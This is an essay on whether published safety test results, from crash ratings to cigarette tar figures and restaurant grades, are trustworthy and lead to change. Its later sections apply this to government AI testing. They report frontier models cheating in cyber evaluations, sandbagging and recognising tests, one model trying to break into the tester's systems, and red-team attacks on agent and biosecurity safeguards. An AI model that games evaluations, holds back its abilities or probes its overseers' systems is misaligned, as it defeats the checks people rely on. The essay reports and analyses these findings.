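User fees are charges on regulated companies that help pay for their regulator. American drug companies have paid them to the FDA since 1992. An application with new clinical data cost a company about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and companies also pay yearly fees for approved drugs. Together the fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. Every five years the agency negotiates the terms with the industry, including target times for its reviews, and Congress then renews the law.

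A company can't buy an approval with these fees, because it owes them whether or not the FDA approves its product. Critics worry instead that staff may come to see companies as customers, and that the industry gets a say in how the agency works. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new products, which was the work companies wanted done faster. Safety monitoring of drugs already on sale had to rely on money from Congress.

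The best-known evidence of harm is about the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, though Carpenter and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a later study. Rushed decisions could explain the difference, but drugs that are difficult to review may also be more likely both to take until the deadline and to cause problems afterwards.

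Defenders reply that the fees paid for more reviewers and faster approvals. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the FDA had used the money to increase its number of reviewers by 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For a patient with no good treatment, a year's wait can matter more than a small added risk. The share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before 1993 to 3.5% in the eight years after.

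On this evidence, the deadlines look more worrying than the source of the money. Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes, or let an agency charge fees without imposing deadlines.

Tax funding does not stop companies from influencing an agency either. NHTSA doesn't charge carmakers for its crash ratings, but in 2025 it delayed its new tests at their trade group's request. According to Safety Research & Strategies, two House subcommittee chairmen in 1982 accused NHTSA's head, Raymond Peck, of secretly meeting with the carmakers' association about a side-impact rule.

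### The Car Book

Politicians interfered with American crash tests before there were any ratings. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, recalled in a 2019 speech that the Nixon White House banned new crash tests in 1969, soon after NHTSA had run its first ones. NRSPP, an Australian road-safety programme, published the speech.

Claybrook had no budget for the rating tests when she started them, so she used money meant for enforcing the legal standard. NHTSA ran its enforcement crashes at 35 mph instead of 30. If a car met the standard at the higher speed, the agency could use that one crash for both the rating and the legal check. If it didn't, NHTSA crashed another car of the same model at 30 mph to see whether the model was legal.

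The agency then had to make the results readable. Claybrook gave the job to Jack Gillis, a young employee with a marketing degree who was working on fuel economy. Gillis ran focus groups and found that buyers cared about safety but wrongly assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe.

His answer was *The Car Book*, a free 68-page guide with crash results by make and model. It also covered fuel economy and maintenance costs, according to a December 1980 notice in The Christian Science Monitor, *Inside Report (4)*. Most of the cars in it had failed crash tests at 35 mph. Claybrook had wanted the book out before January 1981 in case Carter lost the election, which he did a few weeks before the notice appeared.

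Claybrook offered the book on Phil Donahue's television show, and 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. Car company leaders complained in person to her boss, the Secretary of Transportation. He told her she should have warned him, and she pointed out that his office had approved the press release.

Under President Reagan, NHTSA stopped publishing the book. Accounts differ on what happened to the crash results. Consumer Federation of America's *New Government Auto Safety Ratings Will Bring About Safer Vehicles* (2015), a press release from the group where Gillis later worked, says carmakers got the administration to cancel the book and the results in it. Claybrook says her successor dropped the book but was afraid to end such a popular source of crash information. Both accounts could be true if NHTSA kept crashing cars and releasing technical readings but stopped turning them into something a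 buyer could use. Gillis quit and published the next edition privately with the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. By 2019 the book was in its 39th edition.

The 1972 law is an obvious reason the tests survived, but it can't be the only one. NHTSA had taken six years to set up a programme under that law, so a hostile administrator could probably have run it very slowly without breaking the law. Claybrook credits public demand. Gillis's private edition must have helped too, because cancelling the official book no longer kept the comparison from buyers, and the administration would have been blamed for trying to suppress the results.

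The programme survived but was weakened. According to Claybrook, it gained no new tests for 14 years, although NHTSA extended it to light trucks and vans, and Congress gave it its own budget only later.

### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable in 2026. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His replacement held the job for three months, according to CyberScoop's *CAISI* news page. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

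In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report from The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

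In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits The Information's.

Critics fear that officials might now alter or hold back findings to please the technology industry. No altered finding is publicly known, but the June pause is a precedent for holding findings back. Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials behind it.

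Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, because the June executive order gave CAISI no named role in the new process for testing frontier models, and the officials who run that process might pay more attention to CAISI if it worked nearby. More money is more doubtful, because Congress sets the budget, and House members were already trying to double it in June, before anyone reported the move.

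Being close to the officials who make decisions would help CAISI if its main job is to advise them, but if its main job is to inform the public, it needs to be able to release findings that embarrass them, for example that a model they had cleared for release was easy to misuse. CAISI could become much more influential inside government while the public learned less from it.

### Customs that protect publication

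Even where no law requires publication, testers can make a result harder to bury by announcing their method before anyone knows who will do well. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) provides an example from the Insurance Institute. The Institute had already set the year's requirements for its awards, including good ratings in three crash tests and acceptable or good headlights on every version of the car. In September 2026 it named two vehicles that had earned the higher award and released ratings for five other models that had earned neither. Because the requirements were set in advance, a carmaker could object that they were too strict but could not claim that the Institute had changed them to fail its car.

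A regular timetable helps for a similar reason. According to Kids and Cars, Euro NCAP was updating its tests every two years under a long-term plan in 2021. Carmakers knew roughly what to expect, and no official had to decide each time whether the moment was politically convenient. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it has no comparable public schedule.

It also helps to let a company comment on its results without letting it block their release. Before NHTSA published its first results, Claybrook invited the Japanese carmakers to lunch at a 1978 conference in Paris. She told them that their cars had done badly at 35 mph and that NHTSA would publish the results by make and model. The carmakers had no power to stop the release, but by the time of the press conference the next spring, they had statements ready about how they were improving their cars.

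A tester of AI systems that wants the same benefit could send the developer its draft, set a short deadline for corrections and print any remaining disagreement alongside the findings. The developer would have a fair chance to point out mistakes, such as the tester using the wrong settings. If the developer missed the deadline, the tester would publish anyway.

Perhaps the most useful practice is to name the products in advance. Each year NHTSA lists the models it will crash-test. For model year 2026, it named 38, including the Acura MDX and the plug-in Toyota RAV4, and ten vehicles whose crash-avoidance systems it would check. If the rating for one of the 38 never appears, a reporter or a rival carmaker can ask what happened to it. CAISI publishes no such list, so outsiders can't tell whether a report was cancelled or never planned.

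## Whether published results measure real-world safety

An independent agency can publish every result on time and still mislead people if its test measures the wrong thing. The validity of a test is how well its scores match the harm people care about. If a crash test is valid, cars with better scores protect their occupants better in real crashes. A test can produce the same result every time and still have poor validity.

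Checking whether test results reflect real-world safety requires good records of actual harm. NHTSA records every fatal crash on American public roads, so researchers can compare crash ratings with deaths.

### Crash ratings and deaths

In a spending law for fiscal year 1992, Congress told NHTSA to find out whether its crash tests predicted real injuries and deaths. Comparing each model's score with its death rate can mislead, because death rates depend heavily on who drives the car. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) gives the example of the Chevrolet Corvette, which had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars, against 60 for the Volvo 740 and 760. Even after adjustment for car size and the driver's age and sex, the Chevrolet Nova looked about a third more dangerous than the Toyota Corolla, although they were essentially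 the same car.

Kahane, who worked at NHTSA, studied head-on collisions between two cars because both cars are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which driver had been more careful beforehand. The study covered 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or near-identical ones. Kahane used the two cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate the expected number of deaths for each car, then compared it with the actual number.

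In 125 of these collisions, the dummy's chest had decelerated at more than 56 g in NHTSA's test of one car but not in its test of the other. In the cars with the worse readings, 80 drivers died, when Kahane's formula predicted 68.2. In the cars with the better readings, 74 died, against a predicted 77.6. The reduction in risk for the better cars was

1 − (74 / 80) / (77.6 / 68.2) = 0.19, or 19%.

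Other ways of dividing good scores from poor ones gave broadly similar answers, and Kahane put the reduction at about 15–25%.

The effect is substantial, but it came from avoiding the worst cars. Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and cars with average ones, and warned that any particular model could be an exception. The study covered only frontal crashes between passenger cars. A year later *Highway Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, confirmed the link between scores and deaths but questioned whether the test results were consistent.

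Kahane found that the force on the dummy's thigh bones predicted deaths about as well as the chest reading did, although leg injuries rarely kill anyone. The most likely reason is that a well-designed car tends to do well on every measurement. If so, the thigh reading is useful only as long as carmakers improve the whole car. A carmaker that softened the lower dashboard and changed nothing else might get a better score without saving any lives.

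Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used a similar method to check Europe's star ratings. They took Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. For each star level, they divided the number of crashes that killed or severely injured the rated car's driver by the number that killed or severely injured the other driver. The ratio was 31/48, or 0.65, for four-star cars and 135/146, or 0.92, for two-star cars. After adjusting for weight, they found three- and four-star cars about 30% safer than two-star or unrated cars. They found no clear benefit for minor injuries, a category that includes neck injuries with lasting effects.

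Lie and Tingvall also fitted a straight line to their results, which gave a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury for each extra star, but the gains were uneven. With the adjustment that best reflects real crashes, the relative risk was 0.91 for two stars, 0.68 for three and 0.67 for four. Nearly all of the improvement came between two stars and three, though the study had only 59 severe crashes involving four-star cars, too few to rule out a further gain from the fourth star. They cautioned that companies that care about safety tend to do well in the tests anyway, so the study could not show that a car designed purely for the tests would protect people.

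In the most recent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety assessed its own programme. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimated that improvements made in response to the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It compared deaths per registered vehicle between vehicles rated good and those rated lower. The table shows how much lower the death rate was for vehicles rated good, in the kind of crash each test represents.

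| Test | People wearing seat belts | People not wearing them |
|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% of the width | 19% | 44% |
| Front, 25% of the width, driver's side | 20% | 25% |
| Front, 25% of the width, passenger's side | 3% | 16% |
| Side | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% |

The study is weaker than Kahane's in one respect, because Schumacher and colleagues did not adjust for the drivers' age and sex or the vehicles' weight. An earlier study by the Institute, which did adjust for them, found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the driver's-side test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Comparing good vehicles with only the poor ones should show a bigger gap than comparing them with all those rated below good, as the newer study did, so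 its figure of 20% may be too high. However, crash records don't show which frontal crashes hit only the corner of the car, so both figures include many crashes that the test does not represent. The benefit in the crashes it does represent is probably larger.

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that vehicles rated good generally had lower death rates than those rated poor, but that death rates for vehicles with the two middle ratings did not always fall between the two.

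### The smoking machine

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, allowed cigarette companies to advertise tar and nicotine figures from a standard test. The next year it began publishing results for each brand. In the test, a machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length.

The FTC knew that its cigarette test did not match how people smoked. According to its 2008 notice in the Federal Register, no test at the time could copy human smoking, so the agency settled for one that tested every brand the same way. Most health officials then believed that less tar meant less harm.

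Smokers, however, adjust how they smoke to get the nicotine they need. Cigarette makers put tiny holes in their filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke when the machine puffed, but a person could draw harder and get more smoke. David Burns, a medical professor who studied the problem, told CancerNetwork that the holes were also where smokers could cover them with their lips or fingers. The machine always puffed in the same way and never covered the holes, so they lowered the test results without anything like the software Volkswagen used to detect an emissions test.

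A Japanese study, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, checked the nicotine figures on cigarette packets against smokers' urine levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. According to the packets, smokers of the weakest cigarettes (0.1 mg of nicotine) should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as the group smoking the strongest, which averaged 1.1 mg, but their cotinine level was 53% as high.

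Companies labeled brands "light" or "ultra low" based on ranges of the machine's tar figures. The FTC had neither defined nor approved those words, but advertisements cited the "FTC Method", which made the figures look official. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* says companies aimed these brands at smokers who worried about their health, as an alternative to quitting.

The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), a review based partly on tobacco companies' own files, found that the companies had set out to design cigarettes that scored low on the FTC's test. It also found that low-tar cigarettes had not significantly reduced smokers' risk of disease and may have contributed to a rise in lung cancer among long-term smokers who switched to them. Smokers who switched instead of quitting would have been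 better off without the published figures.

The FTC proposed changing the test in 1997. The companies wanted to keep it, and health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance and told companies to stop implying that it endorsed the figures. It had no replacement and admitted that it lacked the scientific expertise to design one.

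The four largest American cigarette makers opposed the withdrawal. Their best argument was that without a common test, each company might choose its own and confuse smokers further. One of them, Lorillard, suggested a disclaimer such as "results may vary". The FTC rejected these alternatives because it thought the figures were likely to mislead people who believed that a lower number meant proportionately less tar. Companies could still advertise tar figures as long as the claims weren't deceptive.

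### The side that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute introduced its quarter-width frontal test, run at 40 mph, in 2012. The test at first covered only the driver's side, because every car has a driver, and the Institute encouraged manufacturers to start there if that meant quicker improvements. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

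Engineers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) repeated a driver-side crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings the SUVs would have earned for passenger-side protection.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
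| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and 10 inches further into the Rogue's. An expert could not reliably have spotted the problem by looking, because the Forester and the CX-5 also performed substantially worse on the passenger's side, though only the RAV4 and the Rogue had visibly different structures on the left and right.

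Some of the differences between the two sides had innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side of any car, and the small gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V could have been chance. But the CR-V and the RAV4 both did well when IIHS repeated its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side. Countries where people drive on the left already ran that test on that side of the car, so companies selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides.

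The driver's-side ratings were accurate for drivers. They misled only people who assumed that the rating also covered the seat beside the driver.

### Why AI scores are harder to check

AI testers have no equivalent of NHTSA's file of fatal crashes. Nobody keeps a full list of the cyberattacks that AI models have helped with, and the worst harms testers worry about, such as a deliberately caused epidemic, are too rare to check test scores against. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, benchmark scores do not reliably predict how models behave in the real world.

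Crash testers can choose realistic conditions. NHTSA's frontal test changes a car's speed by about as much as the average fatal frontal crash does. AI testers have no average misuse to copy, and a model's score depends on the tools, time and instructions it gets. GLM-5.2, for example, did better at mathematics with Z.ai's own prompt. A criminal group might spend months improving its tools, so a low score in a test lasting a few days is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

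Scores can also be too high. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers from public benchmarks. A model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Its score is then misleading in the same way as a good crash rating for a car that is strong only on the tested side, except that the developer may not have intended it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Experiments have found models doing worse in evaluations than elsewhere. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model is holding back. To detect whether a model recognises tests, developers count how often it writes that it is in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that rate in safety evaluations with the rate in ordinary use, because a higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic. It adds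 that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a low count is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

### Models that cheat

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task. In these cyber tests, the models had to break into a simulated system within set limits, and nobody had told them to cheat.

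The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, from 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could move each figure by about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor AISI used to find the attempts could have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

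If testers miss a model's cheating, they credit it with a skill it may not have. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand, and as far as they know, no model has improved its published score by cheating. Reading the records takes time, which testers may not have before a launch. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In one of AISI's own tests, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

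Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a good substitute for checking. The models did not always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Cheating and sandbagging push scores in opposite directions, so a tester can't deal with both by adding a safety margin to every result.

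### Predicting how a model will behave in use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers ran a study similar to Kahane's on everyday misbehaviour by AI models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. After the new model's release, they counted again in real conversations.

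Researchers compared simulated conversations with a more traditional evaluation that uses difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the traditional evaluation predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulated conversations did so 92% of the time. Models were also much less likely to remark that they were being tested in the simulated conversations.

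The new method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Its worst error was for a form of cheating that it predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

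These results are a good reason not to treat a score on difficult prompts as an estimate of how often customers will see a problem. They don't show that CAISI's or AISI's tests are invalid, because those institutes mostly want to know what a model could do for a determined attacker, and a sample of ordinary conversations may not include one.

### Whether publication helps to fix a bad test

Supporters of public testing can reply that a flawed public test is better than a flawed secret one, because outsiders can see what it measures and press for improvements. The passenger-side tests support this argument. The Insurance Institute published the unwelcome results in 2016 and started rating the passenger's side in 2017. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round.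 By 2023 nearly every vehicle the Institute tested was rated good on both sides.

The number of lives the correction saved is less clear. Schumacher and colleagues found that the death rate for people wearing seat belts was only 3% lower in vehicles rated good on the passenger's side. But they counted drivers' deaths as well as passengers', which would hide some of the benefit.

Euro NCAP is trying to correct its tests of driver-assistance systems before they fail badly. An official told Auto Express that everyone knew the formula for five stars, so from 2026 the programme would reserve the right to vary the tests. Carmakers can still read the rules but can't tune a system to one exact scenario.

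The cigarette test is the best evidence against the reply. Anyone could find out how the machine puffed, yet the FTC's guidance lasted 42 years. Outsiders also needed to know how people smoked the new cigarettes and what happened to their health, and the diseases took decades to appear. Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, wrote in 2008 that company research had indicated long before that lower figures did not mean less smoke for the smoker, but that the companies never gave this research to the FTC. A flaw can also persist after it becomes well known. *Protecting public health and the environment* reports that the standard international smoking machines still strongly underestimate what smokers inhale, and that a court in Rotterdam has confirmed this.

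AI testers can repeat an evaluation in days, so once they learned of a mistake, they could correct it much faster than the FTC did. Discovering the mistake is harder, because the evidence about a closed model's behaviour is mostly in its developer's records. Williams and colleagues found that public chatbot conversations also gave useful predictions, though weaker than those from OpenAI's private data. An outside tester could therefore make a forecast before a launch, but would need the developer's figures to check it.

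## What has changed because results were published

Publishing test results can lead buyers to choose differently, makers to redesign their products, outside researchers to find errors in companies' claims, and lawmakers to act. These effects are hard to measure because some of the change would have happened anyway. Cars, for example, were also getting safer for reasons unrelated to ratings.

### Car buyers

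The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed car dealers after it published results from its quarter-width frontal test. The Volvo S60 did well in August 2012, and dealers who gave figures sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, according to *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*. In a later survey, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, sales of the Subaru Forester, which had a good rating, rose 14% in a week, while sales of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell 2%.

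The general improvement in car safety can't explain these jumps in sales, because cars don't become noticeably safer in a week. A sales promotion could explain them, and dealers who had a good week may have been more willing to share their figures. The small fall for the Patriot suggests that a bad rating affects sales less than a good one, but two models over one week are weak evidence.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, found a better way to separate the effect of a rating from the effect of the car. The Institute gives its Top Safety Pick award to models that meet its requirements in up to eight tests, and it often changes the requirements. For example, one test had no minimum result for the 2017 award but required at least an acceptable result for the 2018 award. A car could therefore lose the award without becoming any less safe.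 Duong and Scott held each model's test results constant and examined how sales changed when the requirements did.

A study of new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 estimated that the award raised a model's sales by about 11%. For the average model, that would mean an increase in market share from 0.6% to roughly 0.66%. As a check, the study applied the requirements of earlier years, which should no longer have mattered to shoppers, and found no significant effect. A similar analysis of NHTSA's ratings gave similar results.

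The 11% includes the effect of advertising, since makers and dealers promote the cars that win. Some buyers also get the ratings second-hand. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* notes that Consumer Reports uses NHTSA's results in its own assessments.

Influence over buyers can do harm as well as good. If crash ratings included more information about buyers' own risk, the roads could become more dangerous for everybody else. The ratings ignore the extra protection that weight gives a car's own occupants. Duong and Scott calculated that if the ratings included weight, buyers would respond to a 100-pound rise in the average car's weight by choosing cars about 7 pounds heavier. They put the immediate cost to other people at up to $215 million in road deaths.

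### Carmakers

In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, Adrian Lund, the Institute's president at the time, said that its ratings had prompted carmakers to improve their cars "because they know consumers are paying attention". The Institute has an obvious interest in saying so. Counting the cars that makers strengthened after the new test doesn't prove that the ratings were the cause either, because makers might have made some of those changes at the next redesign anyway.

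The Institute's tests of seven small SUVs on both sides are more convincing evidence. Only one of the seven did as well on the passenger's side, which the Institute did not rate at the time, as on the driver's side. If the makers had simply been building safer cars, both sides should have improved. Passenger-side results improved after the Institute began rating that side too.

Comparing two sides of the same car removes most of the general trend, because both sides have the same model year, maker and price. The comparison is good evidence both that the ratings changed designs and that some makers did no more than the test required. It can't show how many lives the changes saved. The Institute's estimate may count lives saved by improvements that makers would have made without the tests.

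### The missing antidepressant trials

Outside researchers have made good use of the FDA's drug reviews. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in medical journals. The reviews of the four newer drugs came from the FDA's website, while those of the eight older ones were paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the freedom of information law.

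The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Because companies had filed their trial plans with the FDA in advance, Turner and colleagues could count the trials that never reached a journal. They called a trial questionable if it failed on its main outcome but succeeded on several others, or if it gave no clear answer.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
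|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 positive ones, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials, or 51%, to be positive.

Journal articles presented 11 trials as positive that the FDA had not judged positive. In each of these trials, the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two put it below a more favourable one.

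Turner and colleagues also measured how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit. They compared effect sizes, where the effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals inflated it by about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. If patients' results follow a normal curve, an effect size of 0.31 means that about 62% of patients on the drug do better than the average patient on placebo, compared with about 66% for an effect size of 0.41.

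The drugs worked better than placebo overall, even with the missing trials included. The comparison couldn't show whether the failed trials were missing because companies didn't submit them or because editors rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the drugs' 30 trials positive and 15 negative. Journals had accurately reported all the positive trials and seven of the negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count). The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

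The improvement may not be due to the 2008 paper, because several other things changed at about the same time. Leading journals had started to require researchers to register trials in advance, and Congress made registration compulsory in 2007. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. They also criticize the government for leaving more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law uncollected.

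The FDA's files remained useful after the rules changed. Five unfavourable trials of the antidepressant vilazodone never appeared in a journal, but a later review article reported them from the approval file and called them "astonishingly unfavorable".

### Grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants A, B or C cards for hygiene. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores then rose by about 5%, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues estimated the fall at 13.1% in a related paper.

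Jin and Leslie had tried to allow for other changes by using two comparisons. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food poisoning with other digestive illnesses, which clean kitchens shouldn't affect. The effect of the grades would then be

(change in food poisoning in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

This comparison works only if food poisoning in Los Angeles would have followed the same course as in the rest of the state without the restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that it would not. The paper extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added salmonella reports going back to 1964. In the mid-1990s Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history,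 mostly from contaminated eggs, while the north largely escaped it. The outbreak was fading when Los Angeles introduced the grades.

Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the outbreak but no restaurant grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
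| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades that year. They found nearly the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its policy.

They also found a statistical mistake. The original model assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. After they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, they found no significant effect.

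In a reply to the paper, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such an effect should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Inspectors there had more than 20,000 restaurants to visit, usually once or twice a year. Yet the model showed a fall of the same size across ten counties within three months, which an outbreak from a shared egg supply explains much better.

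Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may still have changed how restaurants and diners behaved. But higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than they seem, because inspectors score differently. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems in how grading worked in practice.

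New York may offer better evidence that grades work. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared infections in the city with those in the rest of the state. As the Los Angeles case shows, such a comparison can mislead if the two places had different outbreaks beforehand, so that needs checking.

The Los Angeles finding influenced lawmakers before anyone had checked it. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after 2003, and New York City set aside $3.2 million for its programme. Officials or commentators cited the fall in food poisoning in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Nobody re-examined the figure for nearly 15 years, partly because hospital data are hard to get.

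### What AI developers fixed in private

The best-documented changes from government AI testing did not depend on publishing the results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

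AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched several weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had found and, after one especially effective attack, redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

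These tests depended on unusually close cooperation. The companies supplied internal documents and unreleased versions of their safeguards, and OpenAI stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. A developer might share less if it expected the testers to publish everything they learned.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to describe the work as a success. Neither lists weaknesses that the company decided not to fix. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did the testing, but its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. OpenAI does report AISI's view that the company's safeguards became substantially stronger.

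Developers might fix faults faster if they expected to be named in a public report, as carmakers did with the passenger's side. There seems to be no evidence either way for AI.

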